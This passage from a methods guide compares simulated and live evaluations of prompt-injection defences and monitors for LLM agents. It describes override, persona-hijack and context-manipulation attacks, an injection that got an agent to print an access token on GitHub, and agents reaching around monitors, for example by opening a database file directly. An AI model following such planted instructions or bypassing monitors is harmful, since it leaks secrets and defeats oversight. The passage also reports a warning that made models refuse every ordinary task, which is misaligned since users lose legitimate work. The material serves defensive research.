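$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 10,000 episodes, sampling error is about one percentage point. Assumption error is the gap between the simulator's rules and the real agent's behaviour. If the real agent obeys 73.1% of the time without the guardrail, as assumed, but the guardrail has no effect, the agent also obeys 73.1% of the time with it, and the simulator's figure for that case is off by about 35 points.

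| Episodes | 95% Monte Carlo margin | Assumption error if the guardrail has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 points | 35.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 35.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 35.4 points |

The expected squared error of the estimate is the sum of both contributions:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(p-p_{\text{real}})^2$$

Running more episodes or using more seeds reduces only the term that contains $n$, because every seed draws from the same assumed probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, a larger sample narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

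*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of safety rules for a simulated robot arm, reports averages over five seeds, with 1,000 trials per condition for each seed. With 5,000 independent trials, a rate of 50% has a Monte Carlo margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. The simulator injects rule violations from distributions that the experimenters chose, so the five runs cannot test whether a real robot's violations would follow those distributions.

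A simulator can still help test the method that will later measure a real model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* describes a program that estimates $a$, $b$ and $d$ from an agent's responses. When tested on a fake model with known values, the program estimated $d$ as 1.49 when the true value was 1.5, but it estimated $b$ as 0.67 when the true value was 1. The 95% intervals contained all three true values, although the interval for $b$ ended at 1.01, just above the true value. This form of verification shows how well the program recovers the parameters when the logistic curve is correct, but not whether a real model follows that curve.

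### When a result repeats an assumption

Suppose an experimenter sets $d=1.5$, runs 10,000 episodes and reports that the guardrail cuts obedience from 73.1% to 37.8%. This result is circular because the formula gives both percentages before the simulation starts. The runs can confirm that the program implements the formula, but the reduction is an assumption, not a finding about guardrails.

Circularity is harder to notice in a larger simulator. For a single disguised attack, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports an attack success rate of 63% without a defence, 29% with a warning, and 16% with a warning and spotlighting. Adding spotlighting lowers the rate because the simulator sets the guardrail effect to 2.3 with spotlighting, compared with 1.5 for the warning alone.

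With up to 25 attempts, the simulated ASR reaches 100% for every guardrail. According to the paper, this is because the simulator assumes that guardrails weaken with each attempt. In a separate simulator by the same researchers, persistent attackers beat spotlighting only about 22% to 45% of the time. Neither result is evidence of how real guardrails respond to repeated attempts.

A monitor's result can also be partly circular. The strictest monitor in the same paper permits exactly the actions that the scorer counts as authorised, so its near-zero ASR for many attacks partly follows from how the two were defined, as the paper acknowledges. A more informative test gave several monitors 33 variants of harmful calls, such as calls with disguised web addresses. The simplest monitor that checked a call's arguments allowed 18, an improved version allowed six, and the strictest allowed one. These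 counts came from running the monitors' code and did not depend on any assumed obedience rate.

Simulations can also reveal consequences that are hard to see in the assumptions. The paper models a human reviewer who initially catches 90% of harmful requests. When no monitor limited the agent and a fully compromised model could keep submitting requests, severe actions went through in 92.6% of runs, even with the assumed effects of fatigue and repeated requests switched off. This happened because the agent could make many requests, each with a small chance of approval. The result follows from the assumptions, but it doesn't measure how real reviewers behave.

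### Parameter sweeps

A parameter sweep reruns the simulation over a range of assumed values. For the email agent, keeping $a+bs=1$ and changing only the guardrail effect gives these results:

| Guardrail effect $d$ | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | More than 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 37.8% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 71.9% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 38.5% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 16.6% |

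If attempts are independent and $a+bs=1$, the guardrail keeps ten-attempt success below 10% only if $d$ is at least about 5.5, which would divide the odds of obedience by more than 250. The experimenter can make this conditional claim without knowing the real value of $d$, and can use it to decide what to measure on a real model.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* varies $a$, the agent's general tendency to obey. It reports the following ASRs for a single disguised attack.

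| Value of $a$ | Warning in the prompt | Strictest monitor |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| −1.1 | 27.3% | 4.2% |
| 0 | 52.9% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 7.7% |

The monitor has the lower ASR at every value of $a$, but its advantage ranges from 1.7 to 90.5 percentage points. The ranking is therefore more robust than any single estimate of the difference. The monitor's ASR levels off near 7.7%, or one task in 13, because in one task the attacker wants the agent to put false information in a report it is allowed to write.

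The paper also tries 200 random combinations of parameters, with an attacker who adapts over five attempts. The middle 90% of results run from 5.4% to 7.7% for the monitor and from 54% to 100% for the warning. These ranges depend on which combinations the researchers chose to sample, so they are not confidence intervals for real agents.

A sweep also misses errors in the simulator's structure. All 200 combinations use a logistic curve on which stronger attacks work more often, but the researchers' later test on a real model contradicted that pattern. The experimenter should therefore also vary the structure, for example by using a separate probability for each type of attack or by letting one random draw decide all attempts at an email.

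Some trends in a parameter sweep follow from what the parameter means. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, raising the sensitivity of the component that detects violations increased the detection rate. The robot's recovery rate stayed between 90% and 92% throughout the sweep, which is more informative because it was harder to predict.

### How published studies disclose their stand-ins

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* separates its simulated and real-model results in the abstract and identifies which simulated results depend on the assumption that guardrails weaken. Its methods section follows the obedience formula with "These are assumptions", in bold. The limitations section repeats that the model is mostly simulated and lists the parts that nobody has tested on a real model, including human approval. The paper also gives its seeds and the commands that regenerate the results.

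Pandey and Bhujang base their main results on a hosted model, GPT-4o-mini, and compare the mock analyst with it in a separate section. The mock's predictions differed substantially from the live results, as they state in the abstract. They recommend the mock for debugging and teaching, and call studies based on mocks "hypothesis generators".

In Agent Security Sandbox, the script `reproduce_main_table.sh` can run with the mock provider. According to the documentation's *Reproducibility* page, the purpose of that run is to validate the comparison pipeline, though the script's name might suggest that it reproduces the published findings. The page lists a paid run on a real provider separately.

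Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem in *The MAL Simulator*, where they train agents that are not language models to attack or defend a simulated computer network. They had a more realistic emulated network, but it responded too slowly for training. They state that they evaluated the agents only in the simulator and cannot fully determine how well the agents would perform in the target network.

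A clear disclosure for the email agent would state the main assumptions in the same sentence as the result: "In a simulation that assumes that attempts are independent and that a warning divides the odds of obedience by 4.5, at least one of ten attacks succeeds 99.1% of the time." The methods section would give the other parameters, the seed, the fields in the hash key and the number of episodes.

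## Simulators compared with real models

An experimenter can test a behavioural simulator by running the same cases on a real model and comparing the results. Two papers from 2026 do this for prompt injection. In both, the simulator poorly predicted how often models follow an attacker's instructions and how much guardrails help. One simulator correctly predicted which attack would get past a strict monitor, but its simulated and live runs had so much in common that the results could hardly have differed on this point.

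### A mock analyst built from earlier publications

Pandey and Bhujang compared their mock security analyst with GPT-4o-mini in all 48 combinations of attack, defence and task. Each combination had 120 malicious log entries, such as records of password guessing or SQL injection. In each entry, the attacker had written an instruction into a field that outsiders control, such as the browser name.

- A direct override tells the model to ignore its previous instructions.
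- A persona hijack claims that an administrator has approved the entry.
- Context manipulation imitates the text around the log, for instance with a false end marker followed by the verdict "benign".
- An obfuscated payload starts with a prefix that makes the instruction look encoded.

The model had to classify the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. An attack succeeded if the model called the entry benign, left the intrusion out of its summary or advised against acting.

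The mock's success rates came from publications dated 2022 to 2024, when direct overrides were strong attacks. Its predicted success rate for direct overrides in classification without a defence was 92%. On GPT-4o-mini, they never succeeded in classification, with or without a defence. They sometimes worked in the other tasks, up to 15% of the time in summaries and 9% in recommendations.

Two measures describe the mock's accuracy over the 16 conditions of each task. The correlation between predicted and measured rates is 1 if they lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. The mean absolute error is the average gap between them. The last column gives the error, calculated from the published live rates, of a much simpler forecast that no attack succeeds.

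| Task | Correlation | Mean absolute error of the mock | Error if the forecast is always 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Summary | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Recommendation | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The mock did worse than the constant forecast on every task, though only slightly for summaries. With 16 conditions, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and none of the three correlations reaches that.

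The mock also misjudged the defences. Some of the live results show why they are hard to predict:

| Defence | Persona hijack, classification | Context manipulation, classification | Context manipulation, summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 96% |
| Labelled fields, with a warning that they hold untrusted data | 15% | 17% | 75% |
| The same, plus a keyword filter | 22% | 22% | 27% |
| Labelled fields, plus a fixed set of permitted answers | 33% | 16% | 38% |

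In classification, labelled fields cut the odds of a successful persona hijack by a factor of about 12 but did nothing against context manipulation. A simulator that gives each guardrail the same strength against every attack cannot reproduce both results. Adding another defence on top of the labelled fields made persona hijacks more successful. A simulator that assumes each extra layer helps would miss this.

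### Why one close match is weak evidence

The mock predicted a 95% success rate for context manipulation in summaries without a defence, and the live rate was 96%. But a comparison with 48 conditions will usually contain a few close matches. If the predictions and live rates were unrelated and spread evenly between 0% and 100%, about one of the 48 pairs would agree to within one percentage point by chance.

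The match also covers only the condition without a defence. Once Pandey and Bhujang added defences, the mock underestimated how much of the attack survived, so someone using it to choose a defence would have overestimated the benefit. Validating the mock for that purpose would require its predictions to be close to the real models' results across attacks and defences chosen before anyone saw those results.

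The live results also have limits. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, the log entries came from templates, and the analyst had no tools to misuse, so it is unclear how a newer model would behave. The main rates have margins of error of 7 to 9 points, so sampling error cannot explain a gap of 92 points.

### The obedience formula fails on a small model

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar tested the logistic formula that gives their simulated agent's probability of obeying. The formula starts with the agent's general tendency to obey, $a$, adds $b$ times the attack's strength, and subtracts the guardrail's effect, $d$. If $b$ is positive, a stronger attack must work more often.

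They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had to summarise a document that contained an instruction to make a harmless tool call. The instruction came in six wordings, which the simulator treated as strengths 0 to 5. For each wording, they collected 24 responses with a warning in the prompt and 24 without.

| Assumed strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
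|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience without a warning | 4.2% | 20.8% | 50.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Obedience with a warning | 0.0% | 16.7% | 45.8% | 4.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The wording at strength 2 is a claim that the document's owner requires the call. The wording at strength 3 is written as an urgent system notice and includes an instruction not to mention it. Strength 3 should have worked better than strength 2 but almost always failed, so the numbers label different kinds of attack and do not measure strength.

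A formal test compared the formula, which has three parameters here, with a description that gives each of the 12 cells its own rate. The test statistic was 60.3. The statistic would be about 9 if the formula were right, and a value of 60.3 or more would have a probability of about one in a billion.

The warning had no detectable effect. The model obeyed in 20 of 144 responses without it and 18 of 144 with it, which gave an estimate of 0.16 for $d$, compared with the 1.5 used in the simulator. The reported p-value of 0.69 implies a standard error of about 0.4, so the simulator's value is more than three standard errors above the estimate.

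The low rates at strengths 4 and 5 are hard to interpret because only 58% and 50% of the responses were tool calls of any kind, and a model that fails to produce a call has not necessarily resisted the attack. Aljumaily and colleagues did not keep the log and reconstructed the counts from printed percentages, so nobody can check what the other responses contained. With 24 responses per cell, the 50% rate also has a margin of error of about 19 points.

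### Rerunning the simulation with measured rates

Aljumaily and colleagues then replaced the formula with the measured rate for each wording and reran the simulation. They repeated it 60 times, each time with a different set of plausible rates, so that the result would reflect the uncertainty in the measurements.

The simulation draws plausible rates from a Beta distribution. If all rates are equally likely before the test, 12 obedient responses in 24 give a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 13. Its middle 95% runs from 31% to 69%. One repetition of the simulation might draw 42% for this wording and the next 57%. The spread of the final results shows how much the small sample affects them.

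The difference between an obedience rate of 31% and one of 69% matters a lot for one attempt and little for ten. If attempts are independent, the lower rate gives a 98% chance of at least one success in ten, and the higher rate gives almost 100%. In the rerun, the best attack wording had a ten-attempt success rate of 99.8% without a defence and 99.5% with the warning. These results still support the conclusion that persistent attackers beat the warning, although the formula used to reach it was wrong.

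The result changed more for the detector, a defence that combines spotlighting with a second model call to look for attacks. The original simulation assumed that guardrails weaken with each attempt, so it gave the detector a ten-attempt ASR of 99.8%. The rerun gave 86.5%, with an interval of 71.9% to 95.7%.

However, the calibration test did not include a detector, so the rerun used an assumed detection rate of 60%. About 46% of attempts would succeed without a detector, so about 18% succeed with one, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 87%. If the detector caught 95% of attacks instead, that chance would be about 21%. The published interval does not account for error in the assumed 60%.

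### Live runs on the complete set of tasks

For their final test, Aljumaily and colleagues replaced the simulator with real models but kept its monitors, scorer and 13 tasks. They ran the 1.5B model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at temperature 0.7, with 156 attacks per defence on each model. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 attack episodes by hand for whether the model had proposed the attacker's call, and their labels matched the automatic rule in at least 96% of each sample.

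The table compares attack success rates from the live runs with those from the original simulation of a single disguised attack. The live runs pooled several kinds of attack, so small differences mean little.

| Defence | Simulated | Live, 1.5B | Live, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 66% | 86% |
| Warning | 29% | 65% | 55% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 16% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 7% | 10% | 0% |
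| List of allowed tools | 53% | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 15% | 10% | 21% |
| Improved argument checks | 15% | 9% | 22% |
| Strictest monitor | 4% | 1% | 8% |

The simulated ASR differed from the live ASR by an average of about 20 points for the three guardrails and 7 points for the four monitors. The simulation correctly predicted that the simple and improved argument checks would perform equally well against attackers who do not disguise the arguments of their calls.

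The guardrail errors had different causes in the two models. In the formula's units, the warning's effect was about 1.6 on the 7B model, close to the assumed 1.5, but only about 0.1 on the 1.5B model. These values are approximate because they come from averages over all tasks. The simulation still underestimated the 7B model's ASR with the warning because that model was more obedient even without it. An experimenter who measured the warning's effect on the 1.5B model and applied it to the 7B model would have replaced the assumed 1.5 with a much less accurate value.

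Even the same model obeyed attacks at different rates in different tests. Without a defence, the 1.5B model obeyed 67% of the attacks here, compared with 14% in the calibration test. The tasks and attacks had changed between the two tests, and the harness now accepted calls in more formats.

The simulation was also wrong about the monitor's effect on the 1.5B model's ordinary tasks, which involved no attack. It predicted that the strictest monitor would lower the completion rate from 100% to 98%, but in the live runs the rate rose from 50% to 71%. Without a monitor, the model made unauthorised calls in 40% of these tasks, and blocking those calls let it finish more tasks. The simulated agent made far fewer such mistakes, so the monitor had little to correct.

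### A match at one attempt and a miss at ten

The rerun with measured rates can also be compared with the live results for the 1.5B model. For each number of attempts, both columns assume that the attacker uses the best wording against each defence.

| Defence | One attempt, rerun | One attempt, live | Ten attempts, rerun | Ten attempts, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 69% | 99.8% | 99% |
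| Warning | 45% | 67% | 99.5% | 91% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 46% | 52% | 99.5% | 84% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 19% | 21% | 87% | 38% |
| Improved argument checks | 16% | 12% | 31% | 23% |
| Strictest monitor | 4% | 4% | 8% | 8% |

The detector row shows that a simulator can predict the success rate accurately for one attempt but badly for ten. The rerun gives a wording the same chance of success in every task, so an attacker who keeps trying succeeds in almost all of them. In the live runs, some tasks were much easier to attack than others. A ten-attempt success rate of 38% is consistent with the attack eventually working in five of the 13 tasks and never in the other eight.

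Aljumaily and colleagues calculated the live ten-attempt figures from each task's measured success rate, as the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. For the 7B model with the detector, this gives 0% with an interval of 0% to 0%, because there were no successes to resample. That interval is too narrow. After no successes in 156 attempts, the true rate could still be about 1.9%, and at that rate at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 18% of the time.

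The live runs therefore do not support the simulation's result that the detector collapses, at least for attacks that stay the same. They do not test an attacker who studies the detector and rewrites the email after each failure. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a study in which such attackers bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The detector also reduced ordinary completion on the 1.5B model from 50% to 37%.

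### Why the monitor results had to be close

In the simulation, an attacker with up to 25 attempts succeeded against the strictest monitor in 7.7% of cases. In the live runs, with one attempt per episode, 2 of 156 attacks (1.3%) succeeded on the 1.5B model and 12 of 156 (7.7%) on the 7B model.

The two figures of 7.7% describe different attacks. The simulated attacker adapted and kept trying until the agent obeyed, whereas the 7B model obeyed a fixed attack on the first attempt. All the live successes came from the one task in which the attacker wants a false report. With 12 episodes per task, the 7B model must have obeyed in every episode of that task and the 1.5B model in two. The ten-attempt figures are a fairer comparison. They are 8% for both live models, with intervals of 0% to 23%.

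The close agreement is partly built in. With 13 equally common tasks, the ASR is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{13}\sum_{t=1}^{13}p_t\,m_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the agent proposes the attacker's call in task $t$, and $m_t$ is 1 if the monitor allows that call and 0 if it does not. The simulated and live runs used the same tasks and monitor code, so $m_t$ was the same in both. For the strictest monitor it is 1 in a single task. The ASR therefore had to lie between 0% and 7.7%, whatever the agent did. The scorer was also the same, and it counts as authorised exactly what this monitor permits.

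The live runs could still have revealed a problem, because a real model might have reworded the attacker's call or used another tool in a way the monitor missed. The scorer recorded no attack that succeeded this way in the other 12 tasks, although the models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of all episodes. This is useful evidence about how the monitor's code handles these attacks, but weaker evidence about other attackers, since a simulated agent that tried every call in the attack library succeeded in three of the 13 tasks.

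The models were small and came from one family, and the researchers wrote all 13 tasks. Of the 1.5B model's attack episodes, 13% ended with empty or unreadable output, which may hide some attempts to obey. The simulated human reviewer and the method for tracking untrusted data have not yet been tested with a real model.

### Simulated tools compared with live GitHub jobs

A monitor test with independent tasks and real services could have produced a larger disagreement. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) compared simulated tools with real services, using agents that review proposed code changes on GitHub, where an outsider can hide instructions in the proposal. They ran attacks in real GitHub jobs and in simulated-tool versions of three benchmarks, with real models as the agents in both.

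The comparison covered 69 combinations of attack, model and user task. Fourteen attacks succeeded on GitHub and 55 failed.

| Simulated tools | Real successes predicted | Real successes missed | False alarms | Agreement with GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu had the highest agreement because they predicted that every attack would fail, and most did. A useful comparison must therefore report missed attacks and false alarms separately.

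In one case, the simulation missed an attack because it lacked a file that exists on GitHub. When a GitHub job copies a project's code, it can store an access token in a configuration file, and the attacker asks the agent to print that file's contents. In the simulation, a model that obeyed got an empty reply, so the harness recorded a failed attack. On GitHub, the same command returned a working token. False alarms arose when the simulation lacked a sandbox that blocks the attack in practice.

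Isbarov and colleagues ran each combination five times in each simulation and always got the same verdict, so the simulated results were repeatable even where they were wrong. The miss rates do not apply to agents in general, because six of the ten attack tasks were chosen for their dependence on the state of a real GitHub job, which the three benchmarks were never meant to model.

### Predictions that worked better

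Simulation does better when it extrapolates only a short way from measurements of the same model. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a fitted statistical model to predict the share of harmful requests that will succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. With data from 50 attempts per request, its mean absolute error was 2.3 points, compared with 14.1 for a simpler method. With 200 attempts, the errors fell to 1.3 and 5.5. The target model and the requests stayed the same, so the method had to predict only the effect of further attempts.

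Predicting a new model's behaviour is harder, even with the new model available. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) has a model continue conversations from earlier use to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. In 8 of the 11 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was more accurate than assuming no change. It was more accurate in only 3 of the 9 cases where the rate was more stable. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

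A simulation can also reduce the number of live runs needed. Isbarov and colleagues reconstruct the prompt that a GitHub job would send and try attacks directly on the model, which takes under five seconds per attempt. They then confirm a promising attack in a real job, which takes one to two minutes. Because of this check, an error in the simulation may cause them to miss an attack but cannot lead them to report a false success.

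Outside security, simulators can save more time and model calls. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) trains a small program to imitate language-model agents in a simulated market. A run of 102 market days took 203,100 model calls and about 93 minutes with the original agents, but about two minutes and no model calls with the trained program. An experimenter can therefore explore many settings with the program and reserve live runs for testing its predictions.

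### Why a simulator needs unseen test cases

A simulator can fit all the data used to build it and still fail on the next case. For example, suppose the experimenter had tested the 1.5B model on only the first three wordings without a warning and fitted the logistic curve to the results. The best fit has $a=-2.92$ and $b=1.48$.

| Assumed strength | Fitted curve | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4% |
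| 1 | 19% | 21% |
| 2 | 51% | 50% |
| 3 (not used in the fit) | 82% | 4% |

The curve fits the first three wordings closely but misses the fourth by 78 points. Including the uncertainty in $a$ and $b$ widens the prediction to a range of about 51% to 95%, which is still far from the measured rate. This range accounts for errors in $a$ and $b$ but is valid only if the curve has the right shape, and only a test on new conditions could have shown that it didn't.

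For this reason, a good fit to past runs is limited evidence. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a false claim spreads among cooperating agents, using fitted values for the probability that one agent passes the claim to another and the rate at which agents recover from it. The curves closely follow the live runs for four ways of connecting the agents, but each curve has its own values. The probability of passing on the claim ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, so a value from one network would be a poor guide to another.

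Two studies of large groups of agents use stricter tests. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) fits between 2 and 12 parameters to the decisions of individual agents and leaves the group's behaviour out of the fit, so that behaviour can be used as a test. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) first checks whether a simulator predicts individual responses in conditions left out of the fit. It then replaces the model with the unchanged simulator and compares the group's behaviour with 44 new live runs. An agent-security simulator needs tests of both individual responses and the behaviour they produce together, since the detector example was accurate for one attempt but wrong for a series.

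Varying the wording of attacks is especially important. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found that models which had seemed vulnerable to a few fixed prompts rarely obeyed a separately generated set. On the new prompts, 14 models obeyed in 132 of 7,000 responses. The researchers chose the prompts, models and analysis before collecting the data. A simulator fitted to the original prompts would have greatly overestimated how often models would obey the new ones.

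### A procedure for calibrating a simulator

Suppose the experimenter wants to use a simulator to estimate the attack success rate (ASR) against the email agent when the prompt includes a warning.

1. Before any runs, the experimenter states the claim and the largest acceptable error, for instance ten percentage points for a single attempt.
2. The experimenter divides the attack wordings and user tasks into a fitting set and a test set. Repeats of one email must stay together, because a simulator that has seen nine attempts at an email can easily predict the tenth.
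3. The experimenter fits the simulator to live runs from the fitting set. The fit should allow success rates to vary between tasks, and should include every defence that the simulator will contain.
4. The simulation runs many times with different plausible parameter values. Any value that nobody has measured, such as a detector's success rate, gets a wide range.
5. The experimenter saves the code and predictions, and only then runs the test set on the real model.
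6. The comparison reports the error for each condition, next to the error of a simple forecast such as the average ASR from the fitting set.

Saving the predictions first prevents the experimenter from adjusting the simulator to fit the results. *The Same Zero* (2026), a study of agent defences, used no simulator but first recorded predictions of how each defence would behave and which attack would break it. All five predictions agreed with published data. This is a weaker check than new live runs because the results already existed. Predicting which attacks will work is also easier than predicting an exact rate.

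The test set must be large enough for the chosen margin. Suppose the simulator predicts an ASR of 30% and the attack succeeds in 33 of 100 independent live runs. The difference is only three points, but the 95% interval for the live rate is 25% to 43%, so the true error could be 13 points and the result is inconclusive for a ten-point margin. With 132 successes in 400 runs, the interval would be 29% to 38%, and the simulator would pass if its own prediction were precise. The calibration test had 24 responses per cell, which was too few to confirm a ten-point margin for a rate near 50% but could have been enough for a rate near zero.

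If the simulator fails the test, the experimenter can use the results to improve it, but those results then belong to the fitting set, so the next version needs new test conditions.

The experimenter also has to repeat the whole test when the model changes, and can't assume that a newer model will be safer. In Isbarov and colleagues' tests of instructions hidden in configuration files, the newest Claude and GPT models resisted attacks that had worked on older versions, while both attacks worked on the most capable Gemini model. For a hosted model, the experimenter can rerun part of the test set at intervals and refit the simulator if its errors exceed the margin.

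## Which security claims a simulation can support

A simulation can support security claims that do not depend on how often a model follows an attacker's instructions. For example, a monitor that blocks every message to an unapproved address does so whichever model proposed the message, so a simulated agent can test the monitor even if the simulation assumes the wrong rate. A deployed agent's attack success rate (ASR), however, depends partly on the model's behaviour, so only runs on that model can establish it.

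| Claim | Simulated run | Replayed run | Deterministic self-hosted run | Live run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code runs as specified | Sufficient for the code it exercises | Sufficient for the recorded inputs | Adds malformed and unexpected model output | Adds provider errors and timeouts |
| A monitor blocks a class of calls, whatever the model proposes | Can find a counterexample, but only a proof covers every call | Tests the recorded calls | May produce calls that the designer overlooked | May also reveal actions that bypass the monitor in the deployed system |
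| A result follows from stated assumptions | Sufficient | Tests some assumptions on past responses | Tests the assumptions on one model | Tests the assumptions on the deployed model |
| One defence outranks another | Monitors on a given list of calls, guardrails only by assumption | Monitors, up to the first denial | Yes, for that model | Yes, for the deployed model |
| A deployed model has a given ASR | Gives a prediction that needs live tests | Gives the rate in past runs | Only if that model is the deployed one | Yes, for the attacks and dates tested |
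| A defence withstands adaptive attackers | Can reveal weaknesses in a monitor | No, because the attacks are fixed | Evidence for that model, including attacks that use its weights | Evidence for the deployed model, limited by the attackers' effort |

A simulation can refute the claim that a monitor blocks a whole class of calls, because one harmful call that gets through is a counterexample even if a simulated agent proposed it. Proving the claim is harder, since another call in the class could still get through after a thousand denials.

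### Two defences with the same ASR

In *The Same Zero*, Yajie Yin compared two pairs of defences that both reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, but for different reasons. The agent could transfer money, send email, delete files and post comments. The first pair were monitors. A confirmation gate allowed a high-risk call only if the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and a parameter sandbox checked the call's arguments against fixed rules, such as a list of permitted recipients. The second pair were a warning in the prompt and a keyword filter. The test had 30 attack scenarios, each with 12 variants, and 20 ordinary tasks.

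| Model | Defence | Model proposes a high-risk call | ASR | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | None | 49.2% | 33.3% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-chat | Gate and sandbox | 49.7% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-chat | Warning and filter | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.8% | 25.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gate and sandbox | 31.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Warning and filter | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |

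With the monitors, DeepSeek-chat proposed a high-risk call in half of the attack cases, and the monitors stopped every harmful one. With the warning and filter, it still proposed such a call in almost a quarter of cases but mostly left the arguments empty, so those calls could do nothing. The warning alone also gave an attack success rate of 0% but stopped every ordinary task, while the keyword filter alone let 20% of attacks through and stopped no ordinary tasks. The warning told the model never to take high-risk actions without an explicit user request, and the model evidently refrained from acting on legitimate tasks too.

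The monitors' perfect score is partly a result of how the simulation was set up. The gate had to refuse any high-risk call without a recorded confirmation, and the ordinary tasks presumably included one. Real users may confirm the wrong action or not respond.

Yin then tested both pairs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with DeepSeek-chat and 576 attack cases for each defence. Here the gate allowed payments only to the six account numbers in the benchmark's banking data.

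| Defence | ASR | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Gate and sandbox | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| Warning and filter | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| AgentDojo's own tool filter | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The warning and filter now let some attacks through but no longer stopped users' tasks. Both earlier results had depended on how the model responded to one set of scenarios. The monitors let through three attacks, all password changes. The gate classed password changes as high-risk, but its rule checked only recipients, which password changes don't have.

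These results are only modest evidence that the monitors are better. The difference between 3 successful attacks and 11 could be due to chance (p = 0.056), and the monitors did not significantly reduce the ASR on AgentDojo's travel, workspace and Slack tasks. Yin, the sole author, designed the defences, the scenarios and the theory they were meant to illustrate, and did not run any published monitor in the same harness. Yin lost the detailed logs of the monitors' banking runs. An audit found 11 attacks that AgentDojo's scorer had missed.

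### The argument from all possible outputs

The best argument for testing a monitor without a real model has three premises.

1. The monitor sees every action before it takes effect.
2. The monitor's code and policy are correct, so that the policy forbids the harmful actions and the code enforces the policy.
3. The monitor denies every harmful call that any model could propose.

If all three are true, no model can carry out a harmful action. For a single decision, let $P(c)$ be the probability that the model proposes call $c$, let $H$ be the set of harmful calls, and let $m(c)$ be 1 if the monitor allows the call and 0 if it does not. The probability that a harmful call takes effect is

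$$\sum_{c\in H}P(c)\,m(c)$$

If $m(c)$ is 0 for every harmful call, the sum is 0 whatever the values of $P(c)$. The model affects the result only through $P$, so the conclusion holds for a hosted model, its next version and a simulated agent that always obeys. When the monitor's decision also depends on earlier calls, the third premise must cover every possible sequence of earlier calls.

#### Does the monitor see every action?

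A simulated agent can act only through the calls its author wrote, so this premise is usually true in the simulation by construction. A real agent may have other routes. For example, agents in ClawsBench tried to open the calendar's database file directly. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a browser outside the monitor's control. Testing the premise requires examining the deployed system and, ideally, trying to bypass the monitor there.

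#### Are the code and policy correct?

For the email agent, a simple rule might allow a message only if the address in its "to" field is on an approved list. If the attacker's address is not on the list, the rule is enough to show that the agent cannot email the attacker, whatever the message text, unless the sending tool also has a "cc" field that the rule does not check.

Yin's gate looked for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", but AgentDojo's email tool uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". The gate therefore never checked the recipients of an email, and it gave no error. It would have passed a simulated test that used the field names it expected.

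A policy can also be wrong even when the code enforces it correctly. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user wants to pay a new landlord whose account number belongs to the attacker in other cases. A fixed list of approved accounts must either include this account and allow those attacks, or exclude it and block the legitimate rent payment.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* simulates a fully compromised agent against monitors whose policies may be missing rules, and scores the harm of the agent's worst action from 0 to 10. Under the strictest monitor, the average score was 0.69 with a complete policy, 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, and 10 with no rules. The severity scores are assumptions, but the simulation shows how the monitor's protection depends on its policy.

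The policy may also depend on a model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) studies Progent, a monitor that checks tool calls with deterministic code. A language model writes Progent's rules and can loosen them after reading a tool's results. An attacker might therefore persuade the model to permit a harmful call, which the code would then allow. The premise that the policy is correct must hold for every policy the model could write.

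#### Does the property cover every possible proposal?

An experimenter usually tries a finite list of attacks. Suppose the monitor denies every harmful call on a list $L$. The probability of a harmful action is then at most

$$\sum_{c\in H\setminus L}P(c)$$

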